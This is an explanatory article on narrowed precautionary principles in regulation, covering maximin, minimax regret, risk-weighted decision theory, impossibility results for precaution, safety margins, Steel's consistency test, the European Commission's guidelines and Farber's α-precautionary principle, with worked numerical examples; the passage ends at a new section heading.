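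The worked example assumed that nobody could stop the project once it had started. If people could always stop it before it did any harm, starting now would be worth 80, compared with 72 for waiting, because they would avoid both the harm and the delay. If they might fail to stop it, starting now is better only if their chance of stopping a harmful project is above about 87 percent. Breyer cites no figures on how often agencies abandon half-built projects, but the pressures he describes could easily push the chance below that level. Those pressures are also relevant to whether governments could still halt AI development once whole industries depended on it.

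### Irreversible and catastrophic

A combined principle could apply only to harms that are both permanent and extremely bad, of which human extinction is the clearest case. If the project in the worked example could lose 30,000 instead of 300, the threshold for waiting would fall from 3.2 percent to about 0.03 percent. People would then need much less evidence of danger to justify a year's study.

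When the danger comes from a new project that can wait, both halves of the combined principle support postponing it, because that prevents the worst case for now and keeps open the option of going ahead. The halves conflict when the only way to prevent a catastrophe is itself irreversible.

Suppose a species of mosquito starts carrying a virus that could kill millions of people, though nobody knows how likely this is. Scientists could wipe out the species by releasing a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population. The strongest version of the catastrophic-harm principle favors the release if no other measure would remove the worst case, and if wiping out the mosquitoes could not lead to something as bad. The irreversible-harm principle favors trying nets, insecticide and more research first, because nobody could bring the mosquitoes back if they turned out to matter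 to other species. But if the virus could spread around the world within weeks, waiting could also cause irreversible harm.

The two halves also differ in how much people need to know to apply them. The strongest version of the catastrophic-harm principle needs no probabilities, whereas option value requires at least a lower bound on the probability and some prospect of learning more. A temporary halt to a dangerous project can therefore satisfy both halves while research continues. If further research is unlikely to teach anything more, option value no longer supports the halt, but avoiding the worst case could still be a reason to make it permanent.

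## When is it reasonable to choose by the worst case?

The strongest version of the catastrophic-harm principle relies on the maximin rule, under which regulators choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. If *v*(*a*, *s*) is the value of option *a* when the world is in state *s*, they choose the *a* with the highest value of

min<sub>*s*</sub> *v*(*a*, *s*).

The rule gives no weight to how good the best outcome might be.

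Minimax regret is another rule that works without probabilities, but it counts missed gains. The regret of an option in a given state is how far it falls short of the best option in that state:

*r*(*a*, *s*) = max<sub>*b*</sub> *v*(*b*, *s*) − *v*(*a*, *s*).

People who follow this rule choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

Suppose regulators can let a new technology proceed or restrict it, and nobody can say how likely it is to be harmful.

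| Choice | If harmless | If harmful | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,010 |
| Restrict | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

Both rules favor restricting when the gain from a harmless technology is 100. If that gain rises to 2,000, regulators using maximin still restrict, because the worst outcomes are the same as before. Regulators using minimax regret let the technology proceed, because restricting a harmless technology now carries a regret of 1,980, while the largest regret from allowing the technology is 1,010. Minimax regret favors allowing it once the gain exceeds 1,030.

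Under minimax regret, though, an option that regulators reject can, oddly, change their choice between the others. Suppose the gain is again 100, but there is also a reckless third option that yields 2,000 if the technology is harmless and loses 5,000 if it is harmful. Its greatest regret is 5,010, so nobody who follows the rule would choose it. But it raises the best possible result for a harmless technology to 2,000, which makes the greatest regret 1,900 for proceeding and 1,980 for restricting, so the regulators switch from restricting to proceeding. Maximin avoids this problem. It also requires less information, because regulators need only rank the outcomes, whereas regret depends on the size of the gaps between them.

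### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. Rawls didn't think maximin was a good rule in general. Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three conditions under which Rawls thought it made sense:

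- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The case for maximin is best when all three conditions hold to the highest degree.

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a principle that regulators should take precautions against the worst case when all three hold and the outcomes considered are realistic. In his example, option A leads either to $100 or to getting shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If the odds are unknown, the maximin rule is to choose B, and most people would probably agree.

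The example depends on all three conditions. If the chance of getting shot were one in ten million, A might be the better choice. If $100 would pay for an operation that the chooser's child needs and $50 would not, the extra $50 would matter a great deal to the chooser, and A would no longer look foolish. And if the worst result of A were only a harder slap, there would be little reason to avoid A.

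Gardiner argued that climate change meets the conditions. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage may be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the large cost of stabilizing emissions. He thought a reasonable case could be made that genetically modified crops meet the conditions too. In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power, for cases where the options' best outcomes are equally good.

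Sunstein now finds the examples of modified crops and nuclear power badly out of date. He also points out that Elster dismissed solar, wind and water power as "interesting side options", which is itself a guess about probabilities. People can believe they are reasoning without probabilities and still rely on them when deciding which options to compare.

### Too trivial or too cautious

Critics suspect that Gardiner's principle is trivial, because its second condition limits it to cases where people give up little by taking precautions. If people could avoid a catastrophe by paying $1, they obviously should, and they wouldn't need a philosophical principle to justify it.

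Gardiner's treatment of climate change suggests a reply. The condition concerns how much people value what they give up, and a rich society might give up a great deal of money without caring very much. Sunstein doubts that this covers many real disputes. Following maximin on climate change would require very high spending immediately, and would probably raise energy prices, unemployment and poverty. Following it for every pandemic risk might keep people at home indefinitely. He makes the same point about artificial intelligence, since eliminating its worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains. So the principle isn't trivial, but it probably applies less often than Gardiner hoped.

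Without the second condition, people would follow maximin even when it meant giving up large gains. Economists including Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi objected to Rawls's use of maximin, arguing mainly that only people with infinite risk aversion would choose that way. Suppose one option almost guarantees a wonderful life but carries a one-in-a-million chance of something terrible. The other gives a 60 percent chance of a very bad life and a 40 percent chance of a life just short of terrible. Maximin would require people to choose the second.

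Sunstein replies that the example includes probabilities, while maximin is meant for cases without them. People who know nothing about the odds can follow maximin without being willing to make any sacrifice, however large, to avoid a risk they know is tiny.

He accepts that his reply doesn't work if people know roughly what the odds are. In the table, proceeding has the higher expected value whenever the probability of harm is below about 7.3 percent, or about 66 percent with the larger gain of 2,000. If scientists can show that the probability lies between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, regulators who still restrict because of the worst case are ignoring their most useful information.

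### Does Knightian uncertainty exist?

The economist Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, rejected the distinction between risk and Knightian uncertainty. On this view, we can treat people as if they assign a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal how likely they think it is. For example, someone who drives instead of flying has implicitly compared the dangers of the two.

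Sunstein accepts that choices can reveal beliefs, but says those beliefs may have no basis. His two Labradors, for example, act on guesses about cars and strangers. In Elster's example, a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on that number.

This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty doesn't exist. It is less help to a regulator who still has to decide and may think a poor estimate is better than none. The regulator could treat every possibility as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein calls it arbitrary, and the table shows why. With a gain of 2,000 and equal odds of harm and no harm, proceeding has an expected value of 500 and restricting 15. Now suppose the regulator lists harm to health and harm to wildlife as separate possibilities, each with a loss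 of 1,000. With three equally likely possibilities, proceeding is worth 0 and restricting about 13. The preferred choice switches from proceeding to restricting, even though the regulator has learned nothing new about the technology.

Even if Knightian uncertainty exists, it may be too rare to matter much. Sunstein agrees that regulators can usually give at least a range, which is sometimes enough to decide. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worth adopting anywhere in that range. He insists only that there are exceptions, for example early in a pandemic or with a new technology. Those exceptions are enough to keep maximin as an option, but anyone who uses it has to show that the case is one of them.

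### What avoiding the worst case costs

Sunstein's test depends on how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and on what people lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often roughly estimate both without knowing any probabilities.

Sunstein compares an option that yields either 10 or −5 with one that yields either 15 or −6. The first is better under maximin because its worst outcome is −5 rather than −6. He thinks following maximin here is reasonable only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, for instance if it is a matter of life and death. If that difference hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10, people may prefer the second option.

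It isn't clear what the numbers in Sunstein's example measure. If they measure how much each outcome matters, the gap between 10 and 15 is already five times as important as the gap between −5 and −6, and no further judgment is needed. Sunstein must mean something more like sums of money, where people still have to judge how much each gain or loss matters to them.

Once they have done that, the test comes close to minimax regret. In the table, the regret from proceeding is 1,010, the difference between the two worst cases, and the regret from restricting is 80, the possible gain given up. If the possible gain from proceeding rises to 2,000, the regret from restricting becomes 1,980 and the test favors proceeding. However, Sunstein doesn't reduce his test to a formula, and he leaves the hardest cases to judgment.

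The test can even support the opposite of maximin. Suppose that allowing a technology, rather than banning it, could either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million. Under maximin, regulators would ban it. If society can easily absorb a $10 million loss, Sunstein would consider the maximax rule, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

Maximin can also exhaust a budget. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown odds, as well as many lesser disasters, some of them 90 percent likely. It can eliminate any of these dangers at a high cost. If it follows maximin, it might spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the disasters that are very likely to happen. A regulator who considers one danger at a time could easily miss this problem.

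Sunstein cites some survey evidence that people who lack probabilities treat every outcome as equally likely, which is not how maximin works. This counts against the idea that maximin is common sense. But it cannot show that maximin is wrong, because a common way of choosing can still be arbitrary, and Sunstein thinks it is arbitrary to treat every outcome as equally likely.

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked people to choose a rule for distributing goods. Most wanted the highest average, as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. Sunstein thinks a sensible society would treat dangers similarly, protecting itself against especially bad outcomes without always choosing by the worst one.

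### Giving the worst case extra weight

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a precise way to be cautious without considering only the worst case. In her theory, people use probabilities but may give bad outcomes more weight than probability alone would justify. With two outcomes, they start with the value of the worse one and add the difference in value between the two, multiplied by a function of the better outcome's probability, *p*. A risk-neutral person multiplies by *p*, while a cautious person might multiply by *p*<sup>2</sup>, which is smaller.

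Suppose the technology in the table has a 5 percent chance of being harmful. Proceeding has an expected value of 45, compared with 19.5 for restricting, so a risk-neutral regulator lets it proceed. A cautious regulator who squares the 95 percent chance that it is harmless values proceeding at −1,000 + 0.95<sup>2</sup> × 1,100, or about −7, and restricting at about 19, and so restricts it. But if the gain is 2,000, the cautious regulator values proceeding at about 1,708 and allows it.

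Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable, so she needs a further argument to show that governments should be cautious. She argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Future generations cannot tell us how much risk they would accept, so we should be very cautious about the climate on their behalf. Attitudes to risk matter most in a one-time gamble with an enormous difference between outcomes. Over many small gambles, the results average out, so people with different attitudes tend to make the same choices.

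How much caution is reasonable is still a matter of judgment, and that judgment can change the decision. In the example with a gain of 100, a regulator who used *p*<sup>1.4</sup> instead of *p*<sup>2</sup> would let the technology proceed.

In a later article, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that this kind of risk avoidance is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown odds. If so, caution can be reasonable even when the probabilities are known, so it matters much less that Knightian uncertainty is rare.

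### Can precaution be consistent with trade-offs?

Many defenders of precaution want to avoid catastrophe but would tolerate a slightly higher chance of one in return for a large enough benefit. In 2006 Martin Peterson argued that no consistent decision rule could combine precaution with such trade-offs. His most refined argument has a precautionary condition and a trade-off condition.

Peterson showed that a precautionary condition conflicts with a trade-off condition, given some standard assumptions about rational preference. Under the precautionary condition, people must prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe if the catastrophes are equally bad and their chances are not negligible and differ by enough. Under the trade-off condition, better odds of a good outcome can exactly offset some increase in the chance of catastrophe.

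Steel objected that nobody can say what would "exactly" offset a catastrophe without numerical measures of value and likelihood, which are often missing when people want precaution. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected to Peterson's assumption that people can compare catastrophes with ordinary benefits at all.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, answered both objections by weakening the trade-off condition. The benefit need only make the riskier option at least as good, so exact offsetting is unnecessary. This still leads to trouble. Suppose that differences of less than one percentage point in the chance of catastrophe are too small for the precautionary condition to apply:

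- Policy A has a 2 percent chance of catastrophe.
- Policy B has a 2.6 percent chance but better odds of a large benefit, so it is at least as good as A.
- Policy C has a 3.2 percent chance and even better odds of the benefit, so it is at least as good as B.

Transitivity requires that if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. But C's chance of catastrophe is 1.2 percentage points higher than A's, so the precautionary condition requires people to prefer A. Their preferences therefore violate transitivity.

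A planner could instead ignore any chance of catastrophe below a fixed threshold. Stefánsson shows that this avoids violating transitivity but prevents the planner from judging policies separately. With a threshold of one in 1,000, ten independent policies that each carry a risk of one in 5,000 would all pass, although their combined risk is about one in 500. To avoid this, the planner would have to assess all policies together, which is not feasible.

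Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends Peterson's results to cases where people cannot rank all the options or compare all the likelihoods. He proves two theorems, assuming only that at least one option in any set is acceptable.

Under the precautionary condition in the first theorem, an option is unacceptable if it is more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe, and neither is ruled out if they are equally likely to do so. Under the other condition, if one option differs from another only by moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one, it is the only acceptable choice. Suppose two policies each have a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The first has a 9 percent chance of killing a million people and a 1 percent chance of killing a billion, and the second reverses those chances. Both policies are acceptable under the precautionary condition,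 but only the first is acceptable under the other condition. A defender of precaution can avoid this contradiction fairly easily by no longer counting all catastrophes equally, and Stewart allows that some might do so.

The second theorem, Stewart's, needs only one pair of options for which people would accept a substantially higher chance of catastrophe in return for something else. The precautionary condition prohibits that trade, which gives the contradiction directly. Stewart's theorem is more general than Stefánsson's because it doesn't assume transitivity, but a firm defender of precaution can reject it by denying that any such pair exists. Stefánsson's argument may be harder to resist in practice, since each step involves accepting only a small extra risk.

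Neither philosopher refutes maximin under complete ignorance. Their conditions apply only when people can judge that one option is more likely than another to end in catastrophe. Stefánsson acknowledges this limit on his results, but he thinks we are almost never too ignorant to make such judgments. Anyone who defends precaution in more ordinary cases therefore has to say which trade-offs they accept and how they avoid the contradictions.

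Stewart suggests considering trade-offs first and precaution second. People first keep every option that has the highest expected value under at least one of the probabilities that the evidence allows. Among these, they choose the option whose lowest expected value across those probabilities is highest.

Suppose the evidence puts the chance of harm in the table between 1 and 20 percent. Proceeding is best at the low end of the range and restricting is best at the high end, so both pass the first step. The lowest expected value within the range is −120 for proceeding and 18 for restricting, so the regulators restrict. If the range is 0.02 to 0.05 percent, only proceeding passes the first step, so they allow it. If the gain were 2,000, only proceeding would pass even with a range of 1 to 20 percent. If the evidence rules out no probability, both options pass and the second step is the same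 as maximin.

This seems a better rule than using maximin for every kind of uncertainty, because under it regulators become less cautious as they learn that a danger is small. Steel and the philosopher Paul Bartha reverse the order, so that people avoid catastrophe first and then maximize expected value. Their approach may appeal more to people who think no ordinary benefit can justify a real chance of catastrophe.

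### Choices outside the thought experiment

Rawls could design his choice so that maximin made sense. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) object in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that real policies don't come in that form. They mainly criticize the philosopher Henry Shue, who applied Rawls's conditions to a choice between ambitious and unambitious emissions cuts, but their objections also count against Gardiner.

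Rawls imagined one chooser, or a group facing the same choice, but climate policy involves many governments in different positions. A poor country that cannot rely on others to cut emissions may reasonably decide to burn its own coal, because economic development would help its people cope with a warmer climate. If every poor country did so, the result would be catastrophic. An elected government that adopts strict climate policies may also lose power to one that abandons them. It is therefore hard to say what "we" should choose, although each government can still ask whether its own decision meets Gardiner's conditions.

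The options are also less clear than Rawls's. Nobody knows in detail what a fully decarbonized global energy system would look like. Making ammonia, plastics, steel and cement accounts for about 31 percent of annual greenhouse gas emissions, and ammonia is the basis of the fertilizer that helps feed billions of people. "Ambitious cuts" could mean many policies with very different worst cases.

Steigleder and colleagues argue that some of those worst cases are themselves catastrophic, because cutting fossil fuels too quickly could trap billions of people in energy poverty. Their pessimism about renewable energy is disputable. But if rapid cuts do carry that risk, both options could end in catastrophe, and the argument for maximin is much weaker because it relies on one option having a tolerable worst case. Regulators would then have to compare the dangers on both sides.

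Unlike the people in Rawls's thought experiment, whose ignorance is stipulated, real decision-makers can know something about the risks they face. Scientists may not know the exact temperature at which an ice sheet will collapse but still have good reason to think that collapse is unlikely below some level, or that it would take centuries. A government that assumed complete ignorance would discard that knowledge.

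Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, criticizes Gardiner more generally, claiming that no single decision rule can capture precaution. She uses navigation to argue that people take different kinds of precaution at different stages, from first noticing a problem to resolving it, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. A captain entering fog, for instance, might slow down, post a lookout and measure the depth of the water before deciding whether to turn back. None of those steps requires comparing worst cases. Gardiner's principle could still be useful later, if the captain can learn nothing more and must choose a course without knowing where the rocks are.

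## How do cost, consistency and margins of safety limit the precautions?

Sunstein attached four qualifications to his catastrophic-harm principle. Regulators should consider the full range of risks, including any their precautions create. They should choose the cheapest measures that give the protection they want, and avoid placing the heaviest burdens on the people least able to bear them. They should also weigh the cost itself, so a precaution can be too expensive even when nothing cheaper would work.

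Suppose a strain of bird flu might start spreading between people and kill millions, though nobody can say how likely this is. A government could remove the danger by slaughtering all the country's poultry, but it would first have to ask whether families who depend on eggs and chicken would go hungry. If vaccinating the birds gave the same protection for less money, the government should do that instead. If only slaughter would work, it would have reason to compensate small farmers, who might lose their livelihoods. If the total cost came to a tenth of national income, the government might reasonably accept some of the danger.

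Sunstein doesn't say what cost would be too high. Even if the slaughter were safe, efficient and fairly shared, the government would still need a way to decide whether it was worth a tenth of national income.

### A thousand possible catastrophes

Cost has to count because a society that follows maximin against many possible catastrophes can exhaust its budget. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein gives an example of up to 1,000 hazards, where removing any one is expensive but does no extreme harm, and the combined cost is ruinous. If each precaution cost 1 percent of national income, a country could manage one, would struggle with 20, and could not pay for 1,000, which would cost ten times its national income.

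Maximin still fails when it is applied to all the hazards together instead of one at a time. Suppose each of the 1,000 hazards could cause human extinction, and the country can afford to remove only 20. If it removes them, the worst case is still extinction, but people are poorer until then. Maximin therefore favors spending nothing unless the country can afford to remove every hazard.

A defender of maximin might say that 1,000 is an exaggeration, because a plausibility threshold would exclude most of the list and some precautions work against several hazards. Food stores would help after a nuclear war, an asteroid strike or a huge volcanic eruption. This reduces the cost, but even a country with ten credible hazards has to compare them to decide which to deal with first and how much to keep back for lesser disasters that are very likely to happen. One way to compare them without probabilities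 is Sunstein's test for using maximin, which is based on how much worse the worst case is and what people lose by avoiding it.

### Margins of safety

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set national limits on common air pollutants at levels that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The agency can therefore set a limit below the level at which studies have clearly found harm, to allow for harm not yet detected. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the agency may not consider cost when it sets these limits. But the Act also says that a limit must be "requisite" to protect health, which the Court read to mean sufficient but no stricter than necessary. States can then consider cost when they decide which polluters must cut emissions.

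The Act doesn't specify how large an adequate margin is. Toxicologists can set one without using probabilities. According to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), risk assessors apply a safety factor when they set an acceptable daily intake for a substance, and the size of the factor depends on how uncertain the data are.

For example, suppose the highest dose that causes no detectable harm in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Assessors conventionally divide this by ten because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others, which leaves 0.5 milligrams. If the only studies were short, assessors might divide by ten once more. They don't have to estimate the chance that the substance is harmful at any particular dose. The margin is larger when the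 evidence is poor, so a better study can reduce it.

The method needs a measurable quantity and some level of it that appears safe. Engineers can, for example, build a flood wall a meter higher than the worst recorded flood. The Commission acknowledges that assessors cannot use safety factors when they have no basis for extrapolating, or when they suspect a cause but have not demonstrated it. Many possible catastrophes present these problems. A gene drive that might spread through an entire species, for instance, has no safe dose for assessors to divide by ten.

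Safety margins can also multiply. Neil Manson, in a review of Steel's book, objects that Steel's approach to precaution would count the same harm two or three times. For example, scientists would lean towards finding that a genetically modified crop is dangerous, and regulators would then apply a precautionary rule to the scientists' report, under a government policy that already favored precautionary rules. If each of these three stages added a tenfold margin, the combined margin would be a thousandfold, although nobody had decided that that much was appropriate.

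The Commission separates the caution scientists use in assessing data from the precaution officials use in deciding what to do. It also wants officials to know which safety margins the scientific advice already contains. This should reduce double counting, as long as scientists report their margins and officials take them into account.

### Break-even analysis

Regulators who know the range of possible benefits but not their probabilities can use break-even analysis to work out how large the benefits must be to justify the cost. Sunstein's cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million, and estimates of its benefits range from $150 million to $5 billion. Because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost, regulators can justify the rule without knowing whether the highest is realistic.

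Break-even analysis can also count against a precaution. Sunstein imagines a new technology whose costs are $500 million and whose benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion. A ban would cost society at least $100 million, so regulators should not impose one.

Both examples are easy because the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point. If the cybersecurity rule's benefits might be as low as $50 million, regulators would have to judge whether the true figure was above or below $100 million. They might be able to do that even if they couldn't estimate the benefits more precisely.

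The method also works with probabilities. A rule that costs $100 million and would certainly prevent a $10 billion disaster breaks even when the chance of the disaster is 1 percent. If scientists can give a range for that chance, regulators need only check whether the whole range lies above or below 1 percent.

Under pure Knightian uncertainty, there is no such range. In another of Sunstein's examples, a technology brings $900 million in benefits but could cause many kinds of exceptionally serious harm, and nobody can assign a probability to any of them. If one of these harms would cost $900 billion, the break-even probability is one in 1,000. But regulators can't tell whether the real probability is higher or lower, so the calculation doesn't help them decide.

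Agencies could wait for better data. Until 2023, the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis suggested that agencies consider deferring a decision when data were lacking, but warned that delay has costs too. Sunstein points out that an agency usually can't calculate whether waiting is worthwhile, because it would need the information it is waiting for.

### Consistency first, then efficiency

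Steel's account of proportionality does not need a break-even number. He lets the damage condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy vary from case to case, and calls each combination a "version" of the precautionary principle. A precaution must pass two tests under any version. Under the consistency test, the version that justifies the precaution must not also recommend against it. Under the efficiency test, regulators should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. The consistency test comes first because a cheap precaution might itself threaten a catastrophe.

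In *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, Boyer (2019) quotes a version of the precautionary principle that Steel favors. Under this version, if an activity can lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism, people should phase out or significantly restrict it.

This version of the precautionary principle applies to climate change, for example, because greenhouse gases trap heat, which is a plausible mechanism for harm, and because many millions of people could suffer severely, which Steel thinks we can reasonably call a catastrophe. The principle therefore requires significant restrictions on emissions.

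The next step is to ask whether the proposed restriction could itself plausibly lead to catastrophe. Steel cites estimates that an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050. If the world economy would otherwise have doubled by then, it would grow by 93 to 98 percent with the tax. Steel sees little basis for calling that a catastrophe, so the tax passes this test.

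An immediate ban on fossil fuels would cut emissions faster, but it would also stop much of the ammonia production for fertilizer. This could plausibly cause a famine, so the version that calls for restrictions on emissions also recommends against the ban.

Finally, suppose a government could cut emissions as much as the tax would by writing detailed rules for every industry, at a cost of 5 percent of output. If that loss would not be a catastrophe either, the rules are consistent, but the tax gives the same protection at a lower cost.

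| Measure | Plausible route to catastrophe? | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban on fossil fuels | Yes, famine | Very high | Fails the consistency test |
| Detailed rules for every industry | No | 5% of output | Consistent but less efficient |
| Carbon tax | No | 1–3.5% of output | Preferred |

The consistency test doesn't compare the size of the two dangers. The ban would fail the test even if warming threatened ten times as many people as the famine, so it shares the main weakness of Hartzell-Nichols's restriction on precautions.

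The result of the consistency test also depends on the version of the principle. If the knowledge condition requires only that harm be possible, every precaution fails, as Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle implies. Regulators can then try a version that requires more evidence and see whether any precaution passes. Steel doesn't think that choosing among versions can justify every action. If no version could consistently recommend a preemptive war such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the precautionary principle could not justify that war. Likewise, it could justify a halt to AI development only if some version could consistently recommend one.

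Manson complains that Steel never defines a catastrophe or explains how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This matters for the carbon tax, which would cost between $1 trillion and $3.5 trillion a year in a world economy of $100 trillion. One estimate from the arsenic debate was that every $15 million of regulatory spending leads to one additional death. At that rate, the tax would lead to roughly 67,000 to 233,000 additional deaths a year, and the higher figure may be a catastrophe by Sunstein's definition. The estimate is disputed and comes from the United States, so it's a poor guide to the effects of a worldwide tax. But someone who accepted it could argue that the tax fails Steel's test too.

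The philosopher Christian Munthe raises a different objection in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification* (2015). He argues that Steel's tests limit which measures a given version of the precautionary principle can justify but don't show which version is right. Different versions can pass both tests and still require very different sacrifices. For instance, a token carbon tax is cheaper than an effective one and at least as consistent, so the efficiency test would favor it unless the version specifies how much protection people need. Munthe thinks setting this "price of precaution" requires an ethical argument, which Steel tries to avoid. Boyer similarly warns that nobody can apply Steel's principle without making value judgments.

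The consistency test also fails to solve the problem of the thousand hazards if regulators apply it to one precaution at a time. Each precaution in Sunstein's example would pass because none does extreme harm by itself, even though paying for all of them would ruin the country. Regulators would have to test the precautions together, which means deciding how much to spend on them in total.

### The European Commission's guidelines

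The Commission's 2000 guidelines also call for consistency, but in the sense that precautions should be similar in nature and scope to measures the authorities have already taken in equivalent areas where all the scientific data are available. If a country with malaria had banned similar pesticides, a ban on DDT might pass this test but fail Steel's. Strict limits on a new solvent might pass Steel's test but fail the Commission's if the authorities allowed an equally dangerous, well-studied solvent under looser rules.

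The Commission's test therefore limits how much extra strictness uncertainty can justify. It works well for a new solvent or food additive, which officials can compare with hundreds of others. It is less useful for an unprecedented catastrophe, because officials would first have to argue about which established danger was most like it.

The European Commission considers a measure proportionate if it fits the level of protection that society has chosen. It says officials should not aim for zero risk and should consider less restrictive measures that would protect people equally well, such as tighter controls or provisional limits. A total ban may be excessive in some cases but the only possible response in others. Because choosing the level of protection is a political decision, proportionality limits which measures officials can use but does not determine how much safety they should aim for.

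Under a separate criterion, officials should examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and include an economic cost-benefit analysis where appropriate and feasible. The Commission says they should also consider how well each option would work and whether the public would accept it. It gives the protection of health more weight than economic considerations. Precautions should last only while the evidence is incomplete and the risk is still too high for society to accept, so officials have to review them as research progresses.

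The guidelines say this examination should compare the "most likely" consequences of action and inaction, which is a flaw when dealing with catastrophes. A catastrophic outcome with a 2 percent chance is almost never the most likely one, so an official who took the wording literally would leave out the outcomes that a catastrophic-harm principle is meant to cover. The comparison would also have to include the worst credible outcomes.

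### Is this just cost-benefit analysis?

Finding the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety doesn't determine what that level should be. Turner and Hartzell therefore overstate the problem when they complain that requiring "cost-effective" measures brings back the calculation that precaution was supposed to replace. Considering cost itself, rather than cost-effectiveness, is harder to separate from cost-benefit analysis.

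Steel's rule can give a different answer from cost-benefit analysis even when the odds are known. Suppose an industry has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and the cheapest way to prevent it is to impose restrictions costing $50 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so cost-benefit analysis rejects the restrictions. Steel's rule requires them, provided that the mechanism of harm is scientifically plausible and spending $50 billion would not lead to a catastrophe.

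Paying five times the expected loss needs a justification. In Boyer's summary, Steel argues from history that governments have often dealt with serious environmental problems only after long and very harmful delays, and have rarely rushed into regulations that did serious harm. A rule that leans towards precaution would help correct this. Boyer points out that this record supports the principle only for public policy on health and the environment, where a catastrophe has a plausible mechanism, so using it elsewhere requires other evidence.

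Sunstein's principle is much closer to cost-benefit analysis, and its weakest version is identical to it when the odds are known. When they are unknown, he recommends what he calls a crude version of cost-benefit balancing, in which regulators compare how good or bad the outcomes are without multiplying them by probabilities. The objection is therefore largely right about Sunstein, but he was never trying to avoid weighing costs. He adds a way to weigh them when the standard calculation is impossible.

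That can matter in practice, because agencies sometimes treat a danger they cannot quantify as if it didn't exist. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. Extreme events are often the hardest to quantify because they are so rare that past data seldom include any.

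Farber proposes a compromise that he calls the α-precautionary principle. Officials choose a number α between 0 and 1 to express how pessimistic they are, and value each option at

α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome).

If α is 1, this is maximin. At lower values, the best outcome counts too, so officials have a reason not to give up a very large benefit.

A critic could say that α is a probability under another name. When an option has only two outcomes, weighting the worse one by α is mathematically the same as assigning it a probability of α. This is why, in the earlier table of a technology that might be harmful, proceeding beats restricting only if α is below about 7.3 percent, the same threshold as for the probability of harm.

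The two numbers still have different uses. A probability should vary from one hazard to the next and change with new evidence. Farber treats α as a value judgment that politicians and the public can understand, and suggests that a central oversight agency could set a benchmark for it. Officials could then apply the same degree of pessimism to many hazards.

His method can also cap spending. In his example, one scientific model implies an expected harm of $1 billion and another implies $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. If α is 0.5, officials should treat the harm as $5.5 billion and pay no more than that to prevent it. If α is 0.9, the limit rises to $9.1 billion.

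The limit depends on which models the officials include. Adding a far-fetched third model with an expected harm of $1 trillion would raise the limit from $5.5 billion to about $500 billion, with α still at 0.5. Farber therefore asks officials to consider only worst cases that are plausible enough to take seriously.

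## How plausible must a catastrophe be before the principle applies?

Every narrowed principle needs a plausibility threshold, because without one anyone could change the decision by imagining a worse outcome. Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle relied on this. In the earlier table, regulators who follow maximin restrict a technology because allowing it could lose 1,000. If someone imagines that restricting it could somehow lose 2,000, maximin would require them to allow it instead.

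The irreversible-harm principle has the same weakness, because the worse the imagined harm, the lower the probability needed to justify waiting. In the earlier example, the threshold was about 3.2 percent for a harm of 300. For a harm of 10 billion, it would be about one in a billion, which hardly anyone can distinguish from impossible.

Regulators already ignore some tiny risks. They call these risks *de minimis*, after the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, under which a court would not bother with the theft of one cent. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes de minimis criteria as widespread in US risk regulation. Officials check whether an outcome's probability is above or below some low threshold, and the answer affects what they do. This works well for a food additive with a one-in-19-billion lifetime risk of cancer. It is harder to apply to the dangers that precautionary principles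 are meant for, because nobody has a probability to compare with the threshold.

### Sunstein's puzzle

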